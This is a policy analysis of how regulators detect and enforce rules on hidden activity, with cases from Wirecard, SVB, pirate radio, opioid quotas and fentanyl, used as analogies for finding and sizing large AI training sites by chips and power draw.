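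The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel and BaFin, Germany's federal financial regulator, shared responsibility for checking Wirecard's financial reporting. The panel examined the accounts of listed companies, and BaFin backed it with stronger powers. A review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found deficiencies in their work. EU Reporter's *ESMA identifies deficiencies in German supervision of Wirecard financial reporting* (2020) describes how strict confidentiality rules may have kept the panel and BaFin from sharing what they knew. Teams within BaFin also exchanged information poorly. Germany has since given the whole task to BaFin, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

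The two companies deceived their regulators in ways that call for different checks. An auditor can test a claimed asset by asking whoever is supposed to hold it, but doesn't know whom to ask about a debt the company has left out. A regulator has to search the records of possible lenders to find such a debt, much as it would search for an unlicensed firm.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life-science companies in the United States. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and were expected to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when California's banking regulator closed the bank.

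Supervisors had long known about many of SVB's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Findings are formal notices of problems a bank must fix. Six of SVB's findings concerned liquidity and dated from November 2021, 16 months before the run.

Supervisors responded slowly. They kept rating the bank's liquidity as satisfactory and did not downgrade any of its ratings until August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

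A size threshold contributed to the delay. Tougher supervision began when a bank's assets passed $100 billion, a threshold the Federal Reserve had raised from $50 billion in 2018. SVB crossed it in February 2021, after much of its growth. The Federal Reserve set up a larger team only then, going from about eight people to 20. The new team needed time to learn about the bank, and the rules gave the bank a long time to meet the higher standards.

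One common measure of stable funding, the share of "core" deposits, made SVB look safe to supervisors even though its deposits were concentrated in large uninsured accounts. In three successive annual examinations, supervisors noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk but raised them only as advice. They did not issue a formal finding on this until November 2022.

A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) rejected the Federal Reserve's view that its supervisors had not been assertive enough. He said they were quite assertive, but about processes rather than the risks that destroyed the bank. The list of 31 open findings partly supports him, since at least 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But the six liquidity findings were central to the problem, and supervisors let them stay open. On either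 account, a regulator with full access to a firm can fail to stop it in time.

Access is also less useful when events move quickly. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in 2008, an average of about $1.2 billion a day. SVB lost more than 30 times that daily average in one day. A quarterly report comes too late to help once such a run has begun, so supervisors have to act on the weaknesses they find beforehand.

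### Goodhart's boundary problem

Strict supervision can also drive business to firms that need no banking licence. Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argues that effective regulation is likely to penalise firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside it. The more a rule costs the firms it covers, the stronger the incentive to move business outside the sector.

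In this example, which again uses invented figures, a bank and an unlicensed lender both lend to businesses. Each pays 12% a year for equity. The bank can borrow at 3.5% because its deposits are insured, while the other lender pays 4% but may use less equity.

| Lender | Share of funding from equity | Average cost of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Bank under the original rule | 10% | 4.35% |
| Bank under a stricter rule | 12% | 4.52% |
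| Lender without a banking licence | 5% | 4.40% |

Under the original rule, the bank can lend more cheaply because the benefits of its licence outweigh the burden. The stricter rule reverses this, giving borrowers a reason to switch lenders. The gap may be narrower in practice, since investors usually charge more to lend to a firm with little equity. Still, the benefits of a licence matter to a regulator who wants firms to remain visible.

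Goodhart accepts that critics of any regulatory boundary will be partly right to complain of unfair competition, inefficiency and more expensive loans. Moving the boundary outward would not solve this, because other firms would then be just outside it.

### Finance outside the banks

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, measures how much finance takes place outside banks. Its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) put non-bank assets at $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of all financial assets. They grew by 9.4% that year. Banks' assets grew by 4.7% to $191.25 trillion, according to *NBFIs expanded at twice the rate of banks in 2024*, an article on the trade site Risk.net.

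This is weaker support for Goodhart than it first appears, because the non-bank total includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, which operate lawfully and often under their own licences. Much of their growth also came from rising prices. In funds that hold shares, higher valuations accounted for over 85% of the increase in assets. The 51% share is close to its level before the COVID-19 pandemic, so it does not suggest a steady move away from banking.

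The FSB's "narrow measure" offers a fairer test because it covers the non-banks most like banks, those whose lending or investing may create risks such as a sudden rush of withdrawals. These firms held $76.3 trillion, up 12.7%. Investment funds that investors can leave at short notice held most of this. Finance companies and others that lend using short-term borrowing held only $6.1 trillion and grew by 5.5%, not much faster than banks. These figures are consistent with Goodhart's argument, but they cannot show how much business moved because of stricter rules. Researchers would have to measure that by comparing lending before and after a particular rule changed.

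The figures show that regulators can see the sector as a whole without licensing its members as banks. The FSB builds its totals mainly from national accounts, which record what each part of the economy owns and owes, and adds supervisory and public data. The totals cover 29 jurisdictions with over 90% of the world's economic output. Banks' records also help, because many non-banks borrow from banks or keep deposits with them.

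Individual firms are harder to see. Private credit, in which funds and other non-banks lend directly to companies, has no standard definition in the reports that regulators collect, so national authorities had to identify the lenders from indirect measures and market intelligence. The loans are lawful and both parties keep records of them, but no rule requires the lenders to report them in a common form. Most private-credit lenders also fall outside the narrow measure, because they generally don't depend on money that investors can withdraw suddenly.

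American Banker's *Global nonbank sector surged in 2024* reports that US regulators are looking for ways to bring non-banks into the bank regulatory system. They could require these lenders to file reports without requiring a banking licence. Regulators would learn more about private credit, at a lower cost to the lenders than licensing, and the lenders would have less reason to move their business again.

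## Radio transmitters

Banks show few outward signs of what they do, but a radio station has to send its listeners a signal that anyone else in range, including the regulator, can pick up. Governments license transmitters mainly because two stations using the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other.

A radio signal is also harder to hide than the signs of other activities, because a broadcaster who weakens it loses listeners. A reactor's waste heat and the power fluctuations that can reveal AI computing are by-products, so an operator can try to mask them without losing any output. Military radios can avoid detection by spreading a message thinly over many frequencies, but only receivers set up for that pattern can recover it. An illegal music station can't use this method because it has to reach ordinary car radios.

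The regulator can measure from the street whether a station is powerful enough to need a licence. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, exempts FM transmitters whose signal is no stronger than 250 microvolts per metre at a distance of 3 metres, according to its *Forfeiture Order* (2025) against a Florida broadcaster. In open space, a 100-watt station would produce a signal about 70,000 times as strong at the same distance, so officers can easily tell the two apart.

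### Complaints

People harmed by illegal transmissions often notice at once, for example when listeners hear the wrong programme or a pilot's navigation equipment stops working. They rarely know who is responsible, so they complain to the regulator instead of suing. GAO's *FCC Updated Its Enforcement Program, but Improved Transparency Is Needed* (2017) lists complaints from consumers, industry and public-safety bodies among the FCC's main sources of leads. The FCC opened 3,075 enforcement cases from 2014 to 2016. Its field offices handled about 84% of them, and many of the field offices' cases concerned interference.

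Complaints are a poor guide to how many illegal stations exist. A station on an empty frequency may bother nobody, and a neighbourhood that likes its illegal station has no reason to report it. Victims and regulators can also disagree about how serious the interference is. In July 2015, New York's senators told the FCC's chairman that interference had led the public station WNYC to ask for a different source of emergency alerts, as Radio World reported. They counted at least 34 illegal stations in Brooklyn and the Bronx. Later that month, the chairman wrote that the FCC knew of no complaints that illegal stations had blocked emergency alerts (FCC, 2015).

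### Locating a transmitter

Officers can locate a transmitter by measuring the direction its signal comes from. A direction-finding aerial gives a bearing, which is a line on a map, and bearings from two places cross at the transmitter. If a bearing is wrong by 2 degrees, then at a distance of 10 km the line misses the transmitter by

10,000 m × tan 2° ≈ 350 m.

When two lines with errors of up to this size cross at right angles, the transmitter is within about 500 m of the crossing point, but if they cross at 30 degrees, it could be 1.35 km away. Officers therefore take bearings from well-separated places and then drive closer. At 500 m, a 2-degree error shifts the line by only about 17 m, so they can narrow the search to a building or two and finish on foot with a handheld receiver. Reflections from tall buildings can still mislead them.

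Another method compares the times at which a signal arrives at different monitoring stations. Radio waves travel about 300 m in a microsecond, or millionth of a second, so if a broadcast reaches one station 10 microseconds before another, the transmitter is 3 km closer to the first. The points that meet this condition form a curve called a hyperbola. A third station supplies a second curve, and the transmitter lies where the curves cross. A timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 m, so the stations' clocks must agree closely. They usually take their time from GPS satellites, which makes this method awkward to use against someone who is jamming GPS.

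### Weak, brief and moving signals

Some drivers use GPS jammers to stop their employers from tracking them. CommLawBlog's *Man Fined for Jamming Airport Navigation Gear* (2013) explains that the jammers need little power because the satellites' signals travel some 13,000 miles and arrive very weak. If a jammer affected receivers within 200 m, a truck carrying it at 100 km/h would disrupt a roadside receiver for about 14 seconds. An officer who took two bearings a minute apart could not combine them to locate the jammer, because the truck would have moved 1.7 km in between.

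Newark Liberty International Airport in New Jersey, which lies beside a busy motorway, began testing a satellite-based landing system in late 2009. The system kept briefly losing reception, and investigators reportedly took about two months to trace the fault to a passing driver with a jammer.

They caught another driver much faster. The Federal Aviation Administration complained about interference at Newark in August 2012, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Man disrupts airport using illegal GPS system*. Inside GNSS says the FCC found the jammer on 4 August, at most three days after the complaint. An FCC agent traced the signal to a red pickup truck, and police stopped it at the airport gate, according to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor*. The FCC proposed a fine of $31,875 a year later and eventually settled for $2,360, on condition that the driver kept his jammer off for three years,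 according to CommLawBlog's *Justice for Jersey Jetway GPS Jammer* (2016). Another driver who jammed GPS near the airport settled for $5,000, according to Inside Towers' *NJ Resident to Pay FCC $5,000 to Settle GPS Interference Case*.

A jammer may run for much longer if nobody reports it. According to the FCC, a Florida man told officers that he had kept a phone jammer in his car for 16 to 24 months to stop other drivers from making calls. Agents from the FCC's Tampa office found him in May 2013, less than two weeks after a phone company complained.

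### Pirate radio

A pirate radio station broadcasts without a licence in or next to the AM and FM bands. It is easier to find than a jammer because it usually stays in one building and transmits for hours, but it is hard to stop. In letters in 2015, the FCC chairman wrote that some operators stopped after a warning but that others soon replaced them. Many ignored the warning or moved. The most determined refused to pay their fines and bought cheap new equipment online when officers seized the old. A typical case also took several agents many hours, often at night or at weekends.

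The FCC was short of agents. In 2015 it ordered 11 of its 24 field offices to close, including the one in Tampa. GAO found that field staff had fallen from 108 to 54 by the time the reorganisation ended in January 2017. FCC officials expected no drop in enforcement because they planned to spend the savings of $9 million to $10 million a year on training and equipment, but GAO thought it was too early to judge.

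The evidence since then is mixed. DIYmedia's *FCC Pirate Radio Enforcement Drops to 2004 Levels* reports that pirate enforcement had already fallen to its 2004 level before the offices closed. It then recovered under a new chairman. Radio Online's *FCC's Ramped Up ''Pirate Radio'' Enforcement Yields Results* reports that the FCC opened 306 pirate investigations and issued 210 notices between January 2017 and April 2018. The agency's priorities may have mattered as much as its staff numbers. But a count of notices doesn't show what share of pirate stations the smaller staff missed, or how long those stations stayed on the air.

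Congress responded with the PIRATE Act of January 2020, which raised the maximum fine from $151,005 to $2 million, with a limit of $100,000 per day of broadcasting. Inflation adjustments had raised these limits to $2,453,218 and $122,661 by 2025, and the limits stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown had interrupted the price data (Radio Ink, *White House Freezes FCC Penalties at 2025 Levels*, 2026). The Act also requires the FCC to sweep the five markets with the most pirate stations every year and to return within six months. The FCC chooses these markets by reviewing complaints, so places where nobody complains are unlikely to be swept.

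The sweeps did not begin until late 2022. Congress had provided no money for them, although the FCC's *PIRATE Act Report to Congress* (2022) put the cost of carrying out the Act at $11 million. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated in *S. 1228, PIRATE Act* (2019) that the Senate's version of the bill would require 30 new employees, but the FCC had hired six by January 2026.

The FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists each penalty from the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September. Together they come to:

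| Action | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines proposed | 10 | $750,322 |
| Fines confirmed | 6 | $3,551,097 |
| Settlements | 3 | $26,000 agreed, plus $969,440 if the operators break the terms |

Two operators owed 93% of the confirmed fines. The largest fine, $2,391,097, was for a North Miami station called Radio Touche Douce, whose history shows that detection alone can achieve little. The FCC had known about the operator since at least 2012, when US marshals seized the station's equipment. It fined him in 2013 and 2018, and he paid neither fine. In early 2023 agents documented 22 more days of broadcasting. At the daily maximum, then $119,555, the fine would have been $2,630,210, so the FCC reduced it to the overall limit. It confirmed the fine in June 2025, more than two years after the broadcasts. The operator did not deny broadcasting but said he could not pay.

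The FCC's report omits how much money the government collected. In 2023 an FCC spokesperson refused to tell Radio World whether two New York operators had paid a $2.3 million fine. The FCC cannot collect a fine from someone who ignores it. It has to ask the Department of Justice to sue, and the department may have more urgent cases. DIYmedia's *FCC to Congress on Pirate Radio* reported in 2015 that federal prosecutors in New York would not pursue pirate fines below $20,000. The FCC said that year that it had collected more than 88% of the fines it issued, but this figure covered all its cases, and DIYmedia guessed that nearly all the pirates' fines were unpaid.

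Settlements bring in much less money than the FCC first asks for. A Cape Cod operator who faced a $40,000 fine agreed to pay $7,200 after the FCC reviewed his finances, according to ICQ Podcast's *Pirate Radio Broadcaster Agrees To $7,200 Payment* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office had already estimated that the larger penalties would raise less than $500,000 in extra revenue through 2029.

The PIRATE Act made the maximum fine 13 times larger, but that adds little deterrence if pirates could not pay the old one. Scott Flick, a communications lawyer, told Radio World he assumed that most of them could not afford even much smaller fines. He thought a federal lawsuit would probably deter most people whether or not the government collected the money, but that fines would not deter many pirates if nobody tried to collect them.

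A Supreme Court decision in June 2026 made this weakness explicit. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that, in a case about AT&T and Verizon, the Court held 8–1 that the FCC may issue fines without a jury because its orders do not finally settle the dispute and companies need not pay right away. Anyone who refuses to pay can make the government prove its case to a jury. The Department of Justice has five years to sue and may choose not to, according to Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*. In October the FCC confirmed $20,000 fines in three more pirate cases, but collecting them is "the open question", according to Radio Ink's *FCC Affirms $60K in Pirate Radio Fines in the Northeast* (2026).

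Landlords may be easier to deter than pirate broadcasters, since they generally have more to lose and cannot relocate their property. Under the PIRATE Act, the FCC can fine property owners who knowingly allow a pirate station on their premises. It sent landlords 28 warning notices in the 2025 fiscal year. In its annual report, the FCC mentions no fines against landlords that year and notes that stations often go off the air for a while and then return.

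### Receivers and the British television licence

A broadcast receiver is much harder to detect than a transmitter because, like a private computer running an AI model, it does not need to send a signal to strangers. Britain has nevertheless licensed television viewing for decades. A household needs a licence to watch live television on any channel or to use iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service.

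Detector vans began to patrol British streets in 1952. Older television sets leaked a faint signal from the oscillator used in tuning, and the coils that steered the beam in the picture tube produced a magnetic field. According to official publicity, the vans could use such traces to tell which homes were watching. Modern screens have no such coils, and many people watch on phones or laptops. The BBC has kept most details of its newer methods secret, but one compares the changing light from a window with the programmes on air. In 2016 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that BBC staff had shown under controlled conditions that they could detect viewing on devices other than televisions. The BBC has said that it uses detection evidence to apply for search warrants but has not relied on it in court.

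Enforcement has depended mainly on a database of about 30 million addresses. Officials write to the addresses without a licence and send officers to some of them. Prosecutions usually rely on what the occupier tells the officer or what the officer sees inside. Until 2013, shops also had to report the name and address of anyone who bought a television.

The list works best when almost every household needs a licence. Suppose 95 homes in 100 watch live television and a tenth of those do not pay. About two-thirds of the unlicensed addresses then belong to evaders. If only 80 homes watch and a tenth of those do not pay, eight of the 28 unlicensed addresses belong to evaders. Most visits are then to people who have done nothing wrong. The share of British households that need a licence has fallen as viewers have switched to streaming services, and more than three million households now declare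 that they do not need one. An officer who finds a television has not proved evasion, because it is legal to own one without a licence.

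## Controlled drugs and production quotas

American drug companies have to report who buys their strongest painkillers, as British shops once did for televisions. The reports track each drug from the factory to the pharmacy, so the government had good figures on prescription opioids (painkillers such as oxycodone and morphine) throughout the years when deaths from them were rising.

### The closed system

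The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I covers drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II covers the medicines most open to abuse, including oxycodone and fentanyl. Nearly everyone who handles these drugs, from importers to family doctors, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department. The roughly 1.7 million registrants may supply them only to one another or to patients. Officials call this a closed system and call drugs that leak out of it "diverted".

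The DEA also limits how much companies can make. The U.S. Code requires a yearly production quota for every Schedule I and II drug. As DOJ OIG's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), a report by the Justice Department's inspector general, explains, the limits apply at three levels:

- The aggregate production quota caps the whole country's output of a drug.
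- An individual manufacturing quota gives each bulk producer its share.
- A procurement quota limits how much each company can buy to turn into tablets or other products.

The quotas vary enormously by drug. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) allows 150 grams of heroin, 731 kg of fentanyl and 50,238 kg of oxycodone for sale.

Manufacturers and distributors report to a DEA database called the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). They must report their stocks and every change in them, according to DEA's *ARCOS Registrant Handbook*. By 2012, ARCOS was receiving more than 30 million transactions a year, according to DEA's *Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS)*.

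### Following a tablet to the pharmacy

These reports let the DEA check at each step whether any drugs are unaccounted for, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear material. Suppose a company may buy 900 kg of oxycodone. A tablet labelled 10 mg contains about 9 mg by the quota's measure, so the company can make at most about 100 million tablets. One of its distributors starts the quarter with 2 million tablets, buys 10 million and sells 9.5 million to pharmacies, so it should have 2.5 million left. If it counts only 2.46 million, 40,000 are missing.

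If a distributor tried to hide missing tablets by reporting smaller purchases, its report would contradict the manufacturer's report of the same sale. Unlike plutonium in a reprocessing plant, tablets can be counted exactly, so a shortfall of 40,000 means a theft, a loss or a clerical mistake.

The reconciliation stops at the pharmacy, because ARCOS holds no data on sales to patients (DEA, 2019). If a pharmacy buys 100,000 tablets and sells them all to dealers with forged prescriptions, every figure in ARCOS still balances. States keep their own prescription databases, but they differ on whether federal investigators may use them. When the inspector general's staff did their review, some states asked for a search warrant, and Vermont refused law enforcement all access.

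The DEA can still use ARCOS to spot a suspicious pharmacy from its total purchases. If a pharmacy orders 20,000 tablets from each of five distributors, each order looks ordinary to the distributor, and only the DEA can see that they add up to 100,000. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Regulation enables better coordination of where opioids are going* describes how the DEA collected this information for years but left each distributor to watch for suspicious orders using only its own sales. The agency began sharing anonymised totals in February 2018, and Congress made this compulsory later that year.

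### What the shipments showed

The public first saw detailed ARCOS figures in July 2019, after The Washington Post and the owner of the Charleston Gazette-Mail, a West Virginia newspaper, went to court to obtain them. The Post counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets shipped from 2006 through 2012, an average of about 36 a year for every American. Yearly shipments rose by half over that period, from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion.

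A national average cannot distinguish diversion from treatment, since many people take opioids for good medical reasons. High local figures are harder to attribute to treatment. In 2016 the Gazette-Mail reported that distributors sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone tablets in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of 392 people, enough for 31 tablets a day for each resident. The pharmacy had customers from outside the town, but an analyst with the shipment records would still have had good reason to visit it.

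The DEA had also authorised the growth in production. Its quotas for oxycodone were:

| Year | Oxycodone quota |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 kg |
| 2013 | 153,750 kg |
| 2016 | 139,150 kg |
| 2017 | 101,500 kg |
| 2018 | 95,692 kg |
| 2026 (for sale) | 50,238 kg |

The quota rose by 346% in 11 years. At its peak it was enough for about 17 billion 10 mg tablets, although a quota also covers exports and reserve stocks, and companies do not have to use all of it.

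A quota can grow like this partly because past sales and manufacturers' requests help determine it, and a tablet sold through a corrupt clinic counts as a sale. If patients need 100 tonnes of a drug and dealers divert another 20, a quota based on last year's sales will be 120 tonnes, and the official estimate of need will include the diverted drugs. Officials have to estimate diversion separately and subtract it. The DEA could already consider "any relevant factor", but its rules did not name diversion until 2018.

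### Why the DEA was slow to act

DOJ OIG concluded that the DEA had responded slowly to the rise in opioid abuse and had made poor use of its data and powers. Some of the faults were in the data. Companies could report monthly or quarterly, and analysts waited for a full year of data before listing pharmacies to investigate, so they would not identify a problem that emerged in 2018 until 2019. Companies can still report quarterly, although the DEA asked them in 2024 and 2025 to report monthly.

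ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, found in more than 20 brands. One was tramadol, which Florida medical examiners had detected in 949 fatal overdoses. ARCOS did not cover benzodiazepines either, which are sedatives that are especially dangerous when taken with opioids.

A second DEA database, for suspicious orders, worked much worse. Federal rules require manufacturers and distributors to report any customer's order that is unusually large, frequent or out of pattern. About 1,400 companies had this duty, but the central database contained reports from only eight. The others had sent theirs to local DEA offices, as required. When the inspector general's staff asked several offices for these reports, nobody could find them. The rules also did not require companies to explain why they found an order suspicious.

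However, late and incomplete data cannot explain the whole failure. Yearly figures were enough to identify a pharmacy like the one in Kermit, where orders stayed extraordinarily large for two years. The DEA also had to prove its cases and shut down offenders, but it made less and less use of its strongest power, the immediate suspension order, which bars a registrant from handling controlled drugs as soon as it is issued. The DEA issued 59 of these orders in fiscal year 2011, 14 in 2013 and five in 2015.

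Officials gave the inspector general several reasons. In February 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked an order against Cardinal Health, a large distributor, because the DEA's evidence did not show how the company posed an imminent threat. He let the order stand after the DEA presented the rest of its evidence, but the agency's lawyers became more cautious. Two big operations against Florida clinics also ended that year, and they had accounted for many of the earlier orders. A former head of the DEA called relations between its investigators and lawyers "toxic", and some investigators stopped bringing cases to the lawyers.

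The DEA added that prescriptions were falling, that some registrants had given up their registrations voluntarily, and that it had not issued orders when they might interfere with a criminal case. A 2016 law raised the standard of proof for suspension orders, but most of the decline in those orders had already happened, so the law cannot explain it.

Under the ordinary procedure, from 2010 to 2017, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to decide a case after a judge's recommendation, and the registrant could usually keep trading in the meantime. A doctor who lost a registration could reapply the next day. One doctor whose registration was revoked for serious misconduct moved to another state and obtained a new one, although the office that had handled his case objected.

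The DEA also relied heavily on trust to supervise so many registrants. It rarely investigated doctors before registering them, and it usually did not check when an applicant with a valid state licence denied past misconduct. Headquarters set each office a yearly list of inspections, so investigators who wanted to pursue a suspicious pharmacy had to fit it in around routine visits. One investigator complained of inspecting the same companies repeatedly.

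The DEA finally made a large cut to the oxycodone quota in 2017. Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36% between January 2017 and August 2019, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply as overdose deaths* (2019). Doctors had other reasons to prescribe less, including new medical guidelines, so the quota cut was probably not the only cause.

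Tighter control has brought complaints that it now goes too far. Many of the 5,044 comments the DEA received on its proposed 2026 quotas came from patients who had struggled to fill lawful prescriptions. Some commenters blamed distributors, which now often treat a pharmacy's increased orders as suspicious and may cancel its contract. Others objected that the DEA counts cash payments and visits to several doctors as signs of diversion, although a patient may have lost her insurance or her doctor may have retired. The DEA replied that such cases are few, and that federal drug regulators listed no nationwide shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone. It has since proposed collecting more data from manufacturers to prevent shortages, but Wosińska and Graham (2026) argue in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas* that the proposal is wrong about what causes shortages.

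Quotas also did not limit drugs made outside the closed system. Overdose deaths from heroin rose sharply from about 2010, and by 2017 fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids were killing more Americans than either heroin or prescription painkillers.

### From poppy fields to fentanyl

Heroin comes from opium poppies, which grow in open fields for several months and have conspicuous flowers. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) measures the Afghan crop by satellite. Its analysts examine images of sample areas, tell poppy from wheat by how the plants look at different stages of growth, and scale the results up to the country's farmland.

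In April 2022 the Taliban, who had taken power the year before, banned poppy growing but largely spared the crop already in the ground. UNODC's figures show what followed:

| Year | Afghan land under poppy |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 233,000 hectares |
| 2023 | 10,800 hectares |
| 2024 | 12,800 hectares |
| 2025 | 10,200 hectares |

Alcis, a British company that maps crops from satellite images, independently found a similar collapse in 2023. Few regulators get such a clear view of an illegal industry from outside. But satellites had also recorded the poppy crop's growth to a peak of 328,000 hectares in 2017, after the Afghan government and its allies had spent years and billions of dollars trying to suppress it. The government and its allies could see the fields but, unlike the Taliban, did not control enough of the countryside to clear them.

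Satellites also miss opium once farmers have harvested and stored it. UNODC estimated that Afghan stocks totalled 13,200 tonnes at the end of 2022, possibly enough to meet demand until 2027. A 95% fall in cultivation therefore did not mean an equal fall in supply.

Chemists can make fentanyl entirely indoors, without poppies or any other crop, and its users need far less of it. Pardo, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids*, a study for the research organisation RAND, explain how a few tonnes can meet a demand that once took far more heroin. Another RAND study put Americans' heroin consumption in 2016 at 47 tonnes of pure drug. Fentanyl is roughly 25 to 50 times as potent by weight, so the equivalent would be

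47 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.9 tonnes to 47 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.9 tonnes.

Actual consumption is higher than this, partly because fentanyl wears off sooner and people take it more often. In 2022 a commission set up by Congress estimated that 3 to 5 tonnes of pure fentanyl a year would meet all American demand for illegally supplied opioids.

Heroin and fentanyl differ much more in what an outsider could see than in weight. UNODC calculated that Afghanistan's 2022 opium harvest could make 350 to 380 tonnes of export-grade heroin. If that heroin was about 60% pure, supplying 47 tonnes of pure drug would take around 50,000 hectares of poppies, equal to a square 22 km on each side. Five tonnes of fentanyl would fit in a shipping container, and the laboratories that make it can occupy ordinary buildings. Greater potency shrank the whole activity until its most visible part, the poppy fields, disappeared. More efficient training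 methods might have a similar effect on some AI development.

Customs officers cannot easily make up the loss at the border. Most fentanyl now enters the United States from Mexico, usually in vehicles. If all 5 tonnes came by post instead, in one-kilogram packets, about 14 packets would arrive each day. More than 1.3 billion low-value packages entered the country in the 2024 fiscal year, so about one in 270,000 would contain fentanyl. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of lawful packages would produce around 2,700 false alarms for every packet of fentanyl, even if it caught them all.

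### Chemicals as a choke point

Synthetic drugs still need ingredients, known as precursors, and governments have tried to control these instead. The DEA sets yearly limits for some of them. Its 2026 limit for pseudoephedrine for sale is about 187 tonnes. Pseudoephedrine is a common cold remedy that criminals also use to make methamphetamine.

An older case shows that restricting precursors can disrupt drug production. In 1995 the DEA shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions dropped by half. But producers found other sources, and the price returned to its old level within four months. Purity and admissions were nearly back to their old levels within 18 months.

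Methamphetamine producers adapted again after Congress limited shop sales of pseudoephedrine in 2006 and required shops to keep it behind the counter and record each buyer's name. The number of small laboratories that police discovered fell at first, then rose when producers sent groups of people from shop to shop, each buying a legal amount. Only someone who combined the shops' records could catch these buyers, as with the pharmacy that had five distributors. Meanwhile, large producers in Mexico switched to methods that did not need pseudoephedrine.

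Fentanyl's precursors are harder to control. Producers need only tonnes of them, while world trade in chemicals runs to millions of tonnes, and many of the precursors have lawful uses. When governments control one, producers can often switch to a close chemical relative. The UN's drug commission put two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024. After China banned the whole family of fentanyl-like drugs in 2019, Chinese companies sold fewer finished drugs to Americans and more precursors to Mexican criminal groups. By contrast, very few companies make advanced AI chips, and the chips have no easy substitute.

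The controls may still have had some effect. American deaths involving synthetic opioids fell from about 76,000 in 2023 to about 48,000 in 2024, according to provisional official figures, and the DEA reported that the average purity of fentanyl powder dropped from 19.5% to about 11%. *Did the Illicit Fentanyl Trade Experience a Supply Shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) argues that fentanyl became scarcer, possibly because the Chinese government acted against precursor suppliers. It notes that deaths fell in Canada at about the same time, which a purely American policy would not explain. Part of the fall may also be due to wider use of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and to the earlier deaths of so many of the people most at risk. Researchers had to infer the shortage from purity tests, death records and drug users' posts online, because nobody can count fentanyl laboratories the way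 UNODC counts poppy fields.

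## Large AI training runs: finding the site

The largest AI training runs need sites big enough to see in satellite photographs, as poppy fields are, but smaller runs fit inside ordinary buildings, as fentanyl laboratories do. The size of the site depends mainly on how much computation the run needs, how fast the chips are and how long the developer is willing to wait.

### How large a site a run needs

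The number of chips follows from a simple formula:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × seconds).

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose each chip has a rated speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100, and reaches 40% of it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It then completes

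10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 29,000 such chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 40 megawatts (MW). The same calculation gives these sizes:

| Training run | Chips | Power | Likely cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 29 | 40 kW | Little or none |
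| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | Units like those on a shop or office |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 145,000 | 200 MW | Long rows of towers or chillers |

Only the two largest runs clearly stand out from ordinary industry. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it usually has cooling equipment typical of a much bigger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

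The 10 MW limit comes from one small test, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Electricity records point to a similar limit. One estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But a 0.1 MW load is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Even a 40 MW load is not unique to AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, and these also draw power steadily day and night.

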